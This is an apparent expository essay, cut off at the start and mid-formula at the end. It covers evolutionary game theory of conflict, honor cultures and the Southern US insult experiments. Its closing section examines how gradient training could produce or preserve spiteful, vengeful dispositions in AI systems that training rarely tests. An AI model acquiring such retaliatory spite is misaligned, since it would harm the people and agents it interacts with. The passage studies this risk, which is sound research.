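| Hawk | −7.5 | 10 |
| Dove | 0 | 5 |

If p is the share of Hawks, a Hawk averages p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a Dove averages (1 − p)V/2. The Hawk is therefore ahead by

(V − pC)/2

which is zero when p = V/C. Hawks do better than Doves when they are rarer than this and worse when they are more common, so the population returns to V/C after a disturbance. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, derive this result and note that the same share can arise if every individual escalates with probability V/C. If V is greater than C, everyone escalates.

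In the example, the stable share of Hawks is 40 percent. At that share, both types average 3, whereas a population of only Doves would average 5. Two Hawks meet, and fight, in 16 percent of contests. If an injury subtracted 100 instead of 25, only 10 percent of the population would be Hawks and 1 percent of contests would become fights. More dangerous weapons make fights rarer but never eliminate Hawks.

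### What a Retaliator gains

A Retaliator behaves like a Dove until its opponent escalates, and then it fights back. Among Doves and other Retaliators it never fights, so it averages 5, the same as a Dove. In a population of Doves and Retaliators, where r is the share of Retaliators, a lone Hawk averages 10 − 17.5r. This is less than 5 when r is above 2/7, or about 29 percent.

This is the same problem as in the ten-unit game. Retaliators keep Hawks out, but a Retaliator that meets a Hawk averages −7.5 while a Dove loses nothing. While no Hawks appear, the share of Retaliators can drift below 29 percent. Retaliators also can't easily enter a population of Hawks and Doves, because at the stable mix a lone Retaliator would average 0 while everyone else averages 3. *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (2017) describes the same two outcomes for a game of this kind, and warns that small changes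 in the Retaliator's payoffs may change the dynamics.

Maynard Smith and Price's original simulation was more detailed, with contestants taking turns to use harmless tactics, use dangerous ones or retreat. A win added 60 points to a contestant's score, a serious injury subtracted 100, and each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of causing a serious injury. The strategies included a Mouse, which behaves much like a Dove, and a Bully, which attacks but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting back. A Prober-Retaliator retaliates too, but it also attacks now and then without provocation, and continues only if the opponent does not fight back. The table shows the average scores of a Mouse and a Retaliator against each opponent.

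| Opponent | Mouse earns | Retaliator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −22.3 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 57.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | 23.1 |

Fighting back helps against opponents who stop when they meet resistance, but it leads to a serious loss against a Hawk, who doesn't stop. Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator evolutionarily stable because no other strategy does better against it. They also give a stricter definition, which Retaliator narrowly fails to meet because a Mouse does as well as a Retaliator against both Retaliators and Mice.

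However, probing counteracts drift in their simulation. Once Mice exceed 7 percent of a population of Retaliators, Prober-Retaliators earn more than Retaliators and spread. Mice then start to lose because they don't resist attacks. Occasional unprovoked attacks can therefore maintain a readiness to retaliate that would otherwise be lost to drift, provided that the attackers can be discouraged.

Gale and Eaves pointed out in 1975 that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable, as a population of Retaliators is. With the payoffs above, the mixture contains about 58 percent Hawks, and everyone averages about 20 points, compared with 29 among Retaliators. A lone Retaliator in this mixture would average only 11. Which outcome a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved.

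### Contests of endurance

When animals cannot seriously injure each other, the one willing to continue longer wins. In this "war of attrition", both contestants lose time and energy until one gives up. If everyone were prepared to lose the same amount, a mutant that held out slightly longer would win every contest. If that amount were greater than the value of the prize, V, a mutant that gave up at once would do better. So no single level of persistence is stable.

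Maynard Smith and Price show that a particular mixture of limits on how much contestants will lose is evolutionarily stable. If the prize is worth V, the share of contestants prepared to lose more than x is exp(−x/V), so a contestant is equally likely to give up in the next moment however much it has already lost. With a prize worth 10, half would give up before losing 6.9, while 37 percent would go on past 10. Each contestant loses 5 on average, so their combined losses equal the value of the prize on average.

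Parker's observations of male dung flies fit this pattern. The males wait at cow pats for females to arrive, and their departure times follow the predicted distribution. Males that leave early also mate about as successfully as those that stay. But many males compete at once, and they wait rather than fight, so this is only indirect evidence about contests between two animals.

### When fights to the death are stable

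Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, defines the cost of losing a fight, C, as the difference in expected future reproduction between retreating and losing. For an animal that dies, C is all the reproduction it could have expected after retreating. If the prize is worth 10 offspring and an animal that retreats can expect 8 more in its life, C is 8 and a population in which everyone fights to the death is stable. If an animal that retreats can expect 25 more, the population is unstable, because a mutant that retreated would do better.

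Enquist and Leimar analyzed such fights in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990). In their model, contestants assess each other as they fight, and the fight ends when one gives up or dies. They identify the balance between the value of the prize and the value of the future as an important influence on the outcome. Moore et al. (2008) cite their work for the prediction that animals risking a great deal for a very valuable resource may not assess their opponents at all.

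Maynard Smith and Price had reached a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs in their simulation. Hawk became the best strategy when retreating was as bad as a serious injury, which might be true for an animal that fights only once in its life. Hawk also became stable when a single dangerous move had a 90 percent chance of causing serious injury, because the animal that struck first usually won.

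### Strength and ownership

Most opponents are not equally matched, and the difference can settle a contest without a fight. Suppose again that V = 10 and C = 25, and that the larger animal wins 60 percent of fights. If larger animals always escalate, a smaller one that fights back averages 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 25 = −11, so it does better to retreat. Maynard Smith and Parker show that "escalate if larger, retreat if smaller" is then stable. The opposite rule is also stable, because a larger animal that fought back against a smaller one that always escalated would average −4. They consider this rule unlikely in nature, since a population that starts out ignoring size would probably not evolve toward it.

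A strategy based on relative size can be stable even if animals often misjudge it. In one version of their model, animals misjudge their relative size a third of the time, but the larger animal always wins a fight. Escalating against opponents that seem smaller and retreating from those that seem larger is stable whenever the harm from injury is between about one-fifth and 18 times the value of the prize. Fights can still break out when each animal judges the other to be smaller.

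Animals may also learn about their relative strength during a contest. Maynard Smith and Parker imagine two rams that butt heads in rounds, with each lost round more harmful than the last. If the stronger ram wins every round, the loser gives up after the first. Fights are worst between equally strong rams, because only 28 percent give up after losing the first round and the rest continue until they lose the fourth.

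Ownership can work the same way as size, even if owners are no better at fighting. Animals with the Bourgeois strategy play Hawk when they own a territory and Dove when they intrude on another's. If each is the owner half the time, they average 5, as much as a population of Doves. A Hawk among Bourgeois animals would average 1.25, and a Dove 2.5.

The owner's threat is nevertheless not credible in the game-theoretic sense, because if an intruder did fight, the owner would average −7.5 by fighting back and 0 by leaving. Because intruders retreat, selection favors owners that escalate. But while intruders always retreat, the readiness to fight on is never tested and can be lost through drift, just as an untested plan to reject low offers can.

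Grafen mainly objects that respect for ownership can undermine itself. If animals need a territory to reproduce, and territories last a long time and few are vacant, an intruder that always retreats will probably never reproduce, so it has almost nothing to lose by fighting. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It also applies to a rule that favors larger adults, since the smallest would always have to give way, but not to one that favors older animals, because a young animal that avoids injury will benefit from the rule later. Such conventions therefore work best where a single contest matters little, as among speckled wood butterflies that occupy short-lived patches of sunlight.

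### Being known as a fighter

The best response to a Hawk is to retreat at once, so animals could gain by faking uncontrollable rage, just as they could by faking vengefulness. Maynard Smith and Price point to musth as a possible sign of real recklessness that others cannot fake. Musth is a periodic condition of adult male elephants in which a dark fluid runs down the face. Other elephants avoid a male in musth, and he may keep some of the status he gains even after musth ends.

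*Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) extends the Hawk–Dove game to include bystanders who watch fights and adjust their behavior toward the contestants. This makes winning more valuable and so increases aggression.

Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, find that visible toughness can help a negotiator, just as visible spite can help a seller against a rival, because the opponent adjusts to it. For an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough, presumably because extreme toughness loses too many deals.

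That limit depends on the bargaining procedure. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) shows that toughness can survive in a two-stage game of competing demands, even though players may waste almost everything they could have shared. In the ultimatum game, tough responders again survive only if proposers can see their commitment.

### Getting ahead by losing less

Escalation can spread in a small population even if nobody gives way. Vengefulness spread this way in Huck and Oechssler's small groups, where a rejecter lost less than the others. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (1988), Schaffer adapted evolutionary stability to such populations. He defined a strategy as stable if a single deviator cannot earn more than those who keep to it, whether or not the deviator earns more than it did before.

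The economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of lobbying shows how much difference this can make. Two players spend money to win a prize V, and each player's chance of winning equals her share of the total spending. If one spends x and the other y, the first player's expected payoff is

V × x/(x + y) − x

As she spends more, her expected winnings rise at the rate Vy/(x + y)² per unit. At a Nash equilibrium, this rate must equal 1, the cost of each extra unit. When both players spend the same amount, the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, so each spends V/4.

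For evolutionary stability in a population of two, the relevant quantity is the difference between the players' payoffs:

V × (x − y)/(x + y) − (x − y)

An extra unit of spending now has twice the benefit, 2Vy/(x + y)², because it raises the spender's chance of winning and lowers the opponent's. The cost is still 1. When both players spend the same amount, benefit equals cost at V/(2x) = 1, so each spends V/2 and their total spending equals the prize. The table shows the case V = 10.

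| First player spends | Second player spends | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A player who raises her spending from 2.5 to 5 loses 0.83, but her rival loses 1.67, so she ends up with more than her rival. Once both spend 5, a player who went back to 2.5 would raise her own payoff from 0 to 0.83 but her rival's to 1.67, so selection would favor the rival.

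*Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) gives the general result for n players. Each player spends (n − 1)V/n² at the Nash equilibrium and V/n under the evolutionarily stable strategy, and the difference shrinks as the number of players grows. Ten players together would spend 90 percent of the prize at the Nash equilibrium and 100 percent under the stable strategy.

Stable spending depends on the size of the whole population as well as the size of each contest. If pairs are drawn at random from a population of N, Schaffer's condition gives stable spending of V/4 × N/(N − 1) per player. That is V/2 when N is 2, but only about 0.28V when N is 10 and 0.253V when N is 100. Spending falls as N grows because a player can hurt only one rival at a time, which barely lowers the average payoff of the others in a large population.

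Together, players can even spend more than the prize is worth. Suppose that the chance of winning depends on spending raised to a power r. When r is above 1, the bigger spender has a more than proportional advantage, and *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) finds that overspending can then be evolutionarily stable. With n players and a prize worth V, total spending is rV, as long as r is no more than n/(n − 1). For example, with two players, a prize of 10 and r = 1.5, each spends 7.5 and loses 2.5 on average. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) finds that when players also decide whether to enter, overspending can occur even without this advantage.

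Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts that people would behave this way, because the result requires players to copy whoever is ahead even when everyone is losing money and could avoid the loss by spending nothing. This objection is weaker for organisms or programs that cannot opt out. Leininger replies that in nature the prize comes at the expense of the losers, so the real stake is nV/(n − 1), or 2V with two players, and nobody overspends relative to that stake. The two formulations are mathematically equivalent, but Leininger's interpretation fits a fight over existing territory better than a contest for a prize supplied from outside.

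### Spite toward rivals and strangers

Relative scoring also makes peaceful agreements harder to reach. Suppose two equally strong countries can either share something worth 10 or fight over it in the two-player contest above. A country that cares only about its own payoff would expect 2.5 from the fight, so it would accept any larger share. A country that cares only about the difference between its payoff and its rival's would expect to break even by fighting, so it would refuse any share below 5. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, find more generally that when there are few players, evolutionarily stable preferences lead them to reject a wider range of peaceful divisions than they would at the Nash equilibrium. Konrad and Morath applied similar reasoning in 2012 to spite toward members of a rival group.

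In larger populations, spite can spread if the harm falls mainly on those who behave differently. Forber and Smead showed in 2014 that such spite can produce fairness in the ultimatum game. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) call this mechanism negative assortment, in which players meet someone unlike themselves more often than they would by chance.

The ten-unit game shows why this helps spite. A spiteful player makes low offers but rejects them from others. An unfair player makes low offers and accepts them. When the two play once in each role, the spiteful player earns 8 in total and the unfair player earns 2. Two unfair players earn 10 each and two spiteful players earn nothing, so spite does well only if spiteful players mostly meet other types. As spite spreads, it leaves fewer unfair players to exploit. Fair players, who offer 5 and reject offers of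 2, earn 5 against a spiteful player and 10 against each other. A population may therefore become fair because spiteful players have driven out the unfair ones.

Patra and colleagues find that prejudice can have a similar effect without negative assortment. In their model, prejudiced players make each other better offers, accept lower offers from each other, and treat everyone else worse. The share of spiteful players jumps abruptly once the strength of this bias passes half the difference between a high and a low offer. Because players in the model treat others according to type, the harm again falls mostly on outsiders.

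### Deterrence or rank

In the two-player contest, selection favors escalation because it puts a player ahead of her rival, even though it lowers her own payoff and he responds by spending less. Suppose she commits to spending y and he sees this before choosing. His best response is to spend √(yV) − y, and her payoff is then also √(yV) − y, which is highest when y is V/4, the Nash spending. With a prize of 10, committing to 5 makes him cut his spending from 2.5 to about 2.07, but her payoff also falls from 2.5 to about 2.07. His payoff falls further, to about 0.86.

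By contrast, visible spite between sellers makes the rival cut back enough to raise the spiteful seller's own profit, even in a large population. The owner of a territory also gains in absolute terms when intruders retreat. These gains would disappear if others could not anticipate the escalation or did not respond to it. An advantage in rank would remain, but it would shrink if the same agents competed in a much larger population. It would disappear if selection rewarded each agent for its own payoff regardless of how the others did, as developers can arrange when they train AI systems.

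## Cultures of honor where law enforcement is weak

A herder whose herd can be stolen overnight has much the same problem as an animal defending a territory. Fighting a thief may harm him more than losing the herd would, but thieves are less likely to come if they expect a fight. Anthropologists use the term "cultures of honor" for the many herding societies in which people expect a man to answer even a small insult with force. These societies are probably the best-documented human case in which a norm of retaliation may have spread because it benefited those who followed it.

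### What a reputation protects

Nisbett and Cohen (1996), in *Culture of Honor*, found that traditional herding societies around the world and the US South had features in common. They hypothesized, according to Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024), that men in these places needed a reputation for toughness and quick retaliation to deter thieves. Such a reputation matters most where wealth is easy to steal and the authorities are too weak to prevent theft.

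*Psychocultural Mechanisms of the Propensity toward Criminal Homicide* explains that herds are easier to steal than crops. Growing crops takes many people, and thieves can't easily carry off much of a harvest, but one family can tend a herd and a few people can steal all of it in a night. The article credits the theory to John Shelton Reed, who noticed that the southern counties with the most homicides in the late 1800s and early 1900s tended to be herding counties. *Honor in the Wild* reports that among the Sarakatsan shepherds of Greece, a man's reputation for manliness keeps others away from his family and property, and that violent retaliation raises his honor while aimless violence lowers it.

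A numerical example shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose a raider comes for animals worth 10 units. If the herder fights, he has an even chance of winning. If he loses the fight, he loses the animals and suffers an injury as bad as losing another 25 units. He therefore loses 17.5 units on average by fighting and only 10 by giving up the animals. But suppose two more raiders will come if they hear that he gave in, and that a fight deters them even if he loses it. He would then lose 30 units by giving in to all three, compared with an average of 17.5 by fighting the first, so he does better to fight.

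Suppose a herder who doesn't fight can turn to the authorities, who return stolen animals with probability e. If he gives in three times, his expected loss is 30(1 − e). When e is above about 0.42, this is less than the 17.5 he would lose by fighting. If only one more raider would have come, the threshold is 0.125. Better enforcement can make retaliation unprofitable long before it stops all theft.

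So far this is ordinary investment in a reputation, like a weak chain store's price war. A man who made only this calculation would ignore an insult if nobody could learn of it, or if he had no property that a reputation could protect. But historians of the South describe a norm that left little room for calculation. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) recounts that boys learned to strike back at a challenger without hesitating.

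### Insults in a hallway

Cohen and his co-authors tested whether men who grew up in the South still react strongly to an insult when they have no herd to protect. The participants were white male students at the University of Michigan, mostly from prosperous families. A student counted as southern if he had lived in the South for at least six years, and the southerners had on average spent at least 80 percent of their lives there. In each of three experiments, some students walked down a narrow hallway, where a man working at a file cabinet bumped each of them with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". A control group walked down the same hallway without being bumped or insulted.

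In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers judged that 85 percent of insulted southerners were at least as angry as amused, compared with 35 percent of insulted northerners. The students then completed a story in which a man keeps making passes at another man's fiancée. Among southerners, 75 percent of those who had been insulted wrote an ending with violence or a threat of it, compared with 20 percent of those who had not been insulted. Insulted northerners were slightly less likely to write such an ending than other northerners.

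The second experiment measured cortisol and testosterone in the saliva of 173 students before and after the insult. Cortisol rises with stress, and testosterone is associated with aggression and competition for dominance. In the third experiment, with 148 students, a man 1.91 meters tall and weighing 114 kilograms walked toward each student down a hallway too narrow for both. The researchers recorded how close the student came before giving way.

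| | Insulted southerners | Other southerners | Insulted northerners | Other northerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Distance when giving way | 0.94 m | 2.74 m | 1.49 m | 1.91 m |

On all three measures, insulted southerners differed significantly from the other groups combined. The hallway result is the strongest statistically. The hormone results are less certain because individuals varied widely. Among insulted southerners, the standard deviation of the change in cortisol was twice the average rise.

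Southerners who had not been insulted gave way earliest. This resembles a Retaliator more than a Hawk, since the aggression appeared only after a provocation. But the large man in the hallway had not insulted anyone, so standing up to him was not revenge, though it could restore a student's sense of his own status.

Cohen and colleagues expected a public insult to provoke more aggression than a private one, but the presence of witnesses made little difference. They suspect that their public condition was too weak, because the witnesses were strangers whom the student would never see again. Students in both conditions had little reputation to gain by reacting, so the result is evidence of a disposition rather than a calculation. It is only modest evidence of willingness to retaliate at a loss, because standing one's ground in a hallway risks little. The insult had no effect in a more demanding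 test, in which students chose the strength of electric shocks they expected to receive.

The insult also had no effect on several other measures, including how students completed words, judged faces or interpreted ambiguous situations. Cohen and colleagues conclude that only a clear challenge brings out the difference between the regions. They acknowledge that southerners might have found the insult more offensive because they were less used to rudeness, and that being a minority at Michigan might have made them more sensitive. They answer the second objection by citing national surveys and field experiments that show similar regional differences. Later studies also linked threats to honor with aggression among Turkish and Dutch-Turkish participants, according to the review *The role of honour in interpersonal, intrapersonal and intergroup processes*.

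### Herders, settlers and homicide

White men in the South have a higher homicide rate than white men in the North, but only for killings that arise from arguments or other conflicts, not for those committed during robberies or burglaries. In surveys, southern white men are more likely than others to approve of violence in self-protection or in response to an insult, but not of violence in general.

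Poverty, heat and the history of slavery could also explain the difference, and Cohen and colleagues grant that there is some evidence for each. Their best reply is that the difference is limited to certain kinds of violence, whereas a general tendency toward violence should also show up in robberies and in attitudes to other kinds of violence. This pattern supports the idea that the South has a norm about insults, but it doesn't show that the norm came from herding.

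A closer test uses the places where people from herding regions settled. Many settlers of the South came from the fringes of Britain, where herding was common and governments had been weak for centuries. *A History of Violence* (Grosjean, 2014) finds that places with a larger historical Scots-Irish presence have more homicides today, particularly by white offenders. The association appears only in the South and, more generally, where institutions were historically weak. An earlier version of the paper also reports that the effect is stronger where herding was more common and that other white settlers adopted the Scots-Irish culture.

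The last finding suggests that the norm spread by imitation as well as by descent. The theft-deterrence hypothesis predicts the restriction to weakly governed places, because a reputation for revenge should be worth less where courts protect property. However, places that had weak institutions in the past may still have them, so present conditions could account for some of the violence that the study attributes to an inherited culture.

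The hypothesis should also apply outside the United States. *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (Cao, Enke and colleagues, 2022) combines records of traditional societies and their folklore with global data on conflict and surveys from many countries. The researchers found that descendants of herders experience more frequent and more severe conflict and say they are more willing to take revenge. In a later version, Cao and colleagues add that these groups are more likely to be involved in conflicts motivated by retaliation. This is more specific than a high level of conflict, which might arise because herders compete for pasture.

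The history of homicide is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the herding explanation. According to the encyclopedia article *Culture of honor (Southern United States)*, the historian Randolph Roth found in *American Homicide* (2009) that killings were rare by the mid-eighteenth century, even in the slave South. Homicide rates rose in the slave South after the American Revolution, but in the early nineteenth century they were extremely low in the mountain South and the North. They then soared across the country between the late 1840s and the mid-1870s. If herders had brought a violent culture to the mountains, killings should have been common there from the beginning. Roth instead attributes southern violence to social tensions, including those among people who felt shut out of success.

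Homicide rates may be a poor measure of readiness to retaliate, because few people provoke retaliation when everyone expects it, just as few proposers make low offers in a population of rejecters. But if so, modern homicide rates are also weaker evidence for the hypothesis, since a culture of honor could have either a high rate or a low one. Evidence on what people fight about and whether they approve of fighting is more specific and supports the hypothesis better. Herding may have supplied the norm, while other social conditions determined how often people killed.

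### Four strategies and the police

If honor protects property only while the authorities are weak, a simulated population should lose it as they become stronger. McElreath (2003), in *Reputation and the evolution of conflict*, had already brought reputation into the theory of how conflict evolves. Nowak and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, added a police force. They placed 10,000 agents on a grid, each connected to 48 neighbors and, on average, one more distant agent. A quarter of the agents started with each of four strategies:

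- Aggressive agents attack others who seem weaker.
- Honor agents always fight back when challenged, even against a stronger opponent.
- Rational agents fight back if they seem to be the stronger side and otherwise surrender.
- Interest agents call the police.

Every agent has a strength and a reputation. Strength determines its chances in a fight and whether it survives. Reputation is how likely others think it is to stand up to a challenge and win. Agents can see each other's reputation but not their strength. Aggressive agents start nearly all conflicts by challenging someone, although honor agents occasionally start one too. The target's response changes both its strength and its reputation.

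| Target's response | Effect on its strength | Effect on its reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Fights and wins | Moderate loss | Large gain |
| Fights and loses | Larger loss | Moderate gain |
| Surrenders | Much smaller loss than from a lost fight | Loss |
| Calls the police, who come | No loss | Larger loss than from surrender |
| Calls the police, who don't come | Large loss | Large loss |

When the police do come, the attacker loses more strength than it would by losing a fight. An agent whose strength falls too low dies, and a new agent usually takes its place with a strategy copied from one of the dead agent's contacts, so successful strategies spread. Nowak and colleagues ran 55,000 simulations, varying how often the police came and how much strength an agent needed to survive.

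When the police seldom came, honor agents and aggressive agents survived together, in numbers that rose and fell. In one run, where the police came 5 percent of the time, aggressive agents first spread by displacing rational and interest agents. Small groups of honor agents then grew along the edges of the aggressive areas and took them over, because their reputation prevented attacks and let them build up strength. Once aggressive agents were rare, rational agents replaced most of the honor agents. Aggressive agents could then return, and the cycle began again. Drift can undermine successful deterrence in a similar way in the ten-unit game.

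As the police became more reliable, attackers lost more strength, calling for help became safer, and a reputation for fighting became less useful. When the police came more than half the time, very few honor agents remained, even where survival was easy. Aggressive agents nearly disappeared too, and interest agents and rational agents made up most of the population.

When Nowak and colleagues removed the honor agents from populations with weak police, only aggressive agents survived. In another experiment, they kept the honor agents but fixed their reputations at the starting value. The honor agents almost died out, and aggressive agents took over. So a willingness to fight was useful only because others could learn about it, as in the ten-unit game.

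These results rely on the generous assumptions that all agents know everyone's reputation without effort and that a target gains reputation even by losing a fight. If finding out about others took effort, attackers might stop checking once nearly everybody fought back, and agents who would surrender could go unnoticed. Nowak and colleagues report that the results hold under many changes to the numerical settings. They also found that countries whose constitutions contain more language about honor have less public confidence in the police and the courts, but this correlation cannot show which came first.

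### Why honor norms outlast their benefits

Honor norms can persist long after herding and lawlessness have declined, and they can still do harm. *Honor Values as Identity Content* reports that accidental deaths are more common in southern states, which researchers attribute to people taking risks to strengthen their reputation.

One possible reason for this persistence is that selection is slow to remove a disposition that does little harm, even after it stops being useful. Suppose that 90 percent of a population retaliates and that each generation retaliators leave 2 percent fewer descendants or imitators than others. After ten generations, roughly the time since the Scots-Irish settled in the South, 88 percent would still retaliate. Their share would take about 217 generations to fall to 10 percent. If the disadvantage were 20 percent, their share would fall to 49 percent in ten generations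 and 10 percent in about twenty.

Alternatively, retaliation may still benefit individuals, but for a different reason. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the norm no longer depends on the conditions that created it, because people now enforce it on each other. In surveys, southern white men were more likely than others to describe a man who failed to fight a challenger as "not much of a man". A man who ignores an insult may therefore lose his neighbors' respect even if nobody would have stolen from him.

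Suppose a man loses 2 units on average by retaliating against an insult. If he ignores it, he loses 3 units when all his neighbors believe in the norm of retaliating, and proportionally less when fewer do. Retaliating is better for him if more than two thirds of them believe in the norm. Protecting his property through better policing would not change this calculation. Punishing him for violence could change it, if the punishment raised his expected loss from retaliating above 3. But local institutions may share the norm. In 1934, H. C. Brearley argued that much of the South would not convict a killer who had been insulted and had warned his victim to take the insult back.

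Cohen (1998) finds that in the South and West, places with tighter social organization have more homicides arising from arguments. This fits social enforcement better than a slowly fading habit, since neighbors who know each other well can more easily shame someone for backing down. If honor were only a habit, close ties between neighbors should not make it more deadly.

Enforcement of this kind depends on whom people deal with. *Culture Clash* models two types of reputation, one based on punishing wrongs and the other on a record of cooperative and uncooperative acts. Either can maintain cooperation within a group, but widespread tension can arise when groups that use different types meet. A man who retaliates may gain respect at home but lose it among outsiders, so the norm could weaken as people move away or trade more widely, even without better policing.

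Grosjean's results suggest that honor norms can also disappear fairly quickly. If Scots-Irish settlers took the same norm to places with stronger institutions, its effect on homicide faded there within about ten generations, much faster than it would have under a 2 percent disadvantage. People can abandon a custom within a lifetime by copying neighbors who do better without it. The survival of honor norms elsewhere is weak evidence that selection is always slow to remove a harmful disposition, because people in those places may still reward men who follow the norms.

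## What gradient training rewards and what it never tests

Evolution replaces some individuals with others, while developers train most AI systems by adjusting a single neural network in many small steps. Each step moves the network's parameters along the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Whether this training can produce a system that retaliates at a loss depends on which effects of retaliation the gradient includes.

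In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe four ways training might produce spite. They count vengefulness as one kind of spite.

- Spite can be valuable as a commitment, because others give way to an agent that they expect to accept large losses in a conflict.
- It can be a direct proxy for reward. If developers keep only the highest scorer among competing agents, hurting rivals improves an agent's chances whether or not they react.
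- A system can pick it up from people, for example by imitating someone who often retaliates without benefiting.
- It can result from faulty generalization, when a system extends a response that was useful in training to situations where it is not.

Visible vengefulness spread in the ten-unit game because of its commitment value, which the usual way of computing a gradient leaves out. Training can still preserve a harsh response that is never used during training.

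### A responder that learns by gradient steps

Suppose a program plays the responder in the ten-unit game and rejects an offer of 2 with probability p. It has one adjustable parameter, θ, and p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so p rises from 0 toward 1 as θ increases. If a share ℓ of offers are low, the program earns on average

5(1 − ℓ) + 2ℓ(1 − p)

In independent learning, each agent improves its own reward and treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. The share ℓ is then a constant, and the gradient with respect to θ is

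−2ℓp(1 − p)

This is never positive, so training can only make the responder more willing to accept. The replicator equation for rejecters has the same right-hand side, with ℓ as the share of greedy proposers, but it gives the change in the share of rejecters rather than the change in θ.

The responder learns faster when it receives low offers more often. With a step size of 0.1, lowering p from 90 to 10 percent takes about 270 steps if half of all offers are low, and about 13,300 if one in a hundred is. If no offers are low, p does not change.

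The factor p(1 − p) slows learning further when the responder almost always rejects, because it rarely finds out what accepting would bring. A responder that starts with a 99 percent probability of rejecting needs about 950 steps to come down to 90 percent, even if half of all offers are low. A strong initial tendency to retaliate can therefore survive a lot of training against it.

### Punishments that never happen

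Macé and colleagues give the example of "grim trigger", a strategy for repeated games that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. If everyone in a trained population follows this strategy, nobody defects and the punishment never occurs, so the gradient contains no information about whether the punishment is too harsh. Drift can remove an unused threat from an evolving population, and updates made for other situations can strengthen or weaken an unused response in a neural network.

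Random behavior during training provides some protection because it sometimes triggers retaliation. Suppose two grim-trigger players meet for 100 rounds and each defects by accident once in a thousand moves. About 18 percent of games will include at least one accident, after which the players lose the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the game. Milder punishment would preserve more of those benefits, so training can favor it. If accidents happen once in 100,000 moves, only 0.2 percent of games will include one.

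An experiment in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard a harsh policy can be to detect. The agents punish according to a built-in rule. A separate network estimates which actions by others harm an agent most, and the rule penalizes those actions, with the punisher losing as much as the offender. If the offender's behavior does not improve, the rule makes punishment less likely.

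Tang and colleagues also tested a version that never reduced its punishment. When its agents played each other in the Coin Game, in which players collect colored coins, their combined score was 24.617, compared with 24.628 for the adaptive version. In three other games the scores differed by less than 0.15 percent. These scores exclude what agents lost by being fined and by punishing others. The agents had learned to avoid punishment, so they seldom triggered it. The difference appeared only against programs that kept misbehaving, which the unforgiving version went on punishing to no effect.

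The adaptive rule is closer to bluffing than to vengefulness, because an opponent who defects for long enough can outlast it. The rule also isn't evidence that agents learn to punish on their own. When Tang and colleagues gave ordinary independent learners a punishing action, the learners generally failed to use it to establish cooperation. Another method in the comparison gave agents an artificial reward for punishing in line with a group consensus. In the Coin Game, this made punishment a direct proxy for reward, and both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

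### When proposers react to the policy

The responder's prospects change if proposers adjust to its readiness to reject. Let ℓ(p) be the share of low offers when the responder rejects with probability p. Its average payoff is now

5 − ℓ(p)(3 + 2p)

A slightly higher p increases this payoff when

−ℓ′(p)(3 + 2p) > 2ℓ(p)

where ℓ′(p) is the rate at which low offers change as p rises. The left side is the gain from receiving fewer low offers, and the right side is the loss from rejecting more of those that still come.

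If ℓ(p) = 1 − p, rejecting more always raises the average payoff, from 2 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 1. If proposers react half as strongly, so that ℓ(p) = 1 − p/2, the payoff first falls from 2 to about 1.94 at p = 1/4 and then rises to 2.5 at p = 1. A responder that starts below 1/4 would then still learn to accept, even if its gradient fully accounted for the proposers' reaction. Rare rejecters in an evolving population face the same obstacle when proposers seldom recognize them.

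An ordinary policy gradient leaves out the proposers' reaction. It runs many games and makes an action more likely if a better result than usual followed it in the same game. The responder acts after the offer, so within a game, rejection can only turn 2 units into 0. If proposers learn from experience, their better offers come in later games, and the algorithm gives the earlier rejection no credit for them. If proposers can inspect the policy in advance, the better offer comes in the same game but before the responder acts, so the algorithm still doesn't credit the responder's readiness to reject. A procedure that compared whole agents by their results would count the better offers in both cases.

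### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping is training in which an agent takes into account how its behavior changes what the other agents learn. The best-known early method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. If V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected rewards, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to their parameters, the first agent's update is

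δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the independent learner's update, with step size δ. The second term combines how the first agent's parameters change the other agent's next learning step, which has size η, with how that step changes the first agent's reward.

In the ten-unit game, suppose the proposer also learns, with ℓ = σ(φ) for some parameter φ. The responder's LOLA update is then proportional to

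p(1 − p)ℓ × [8η(3 + 2p)ℓ(1 − ℓ)² − 2]

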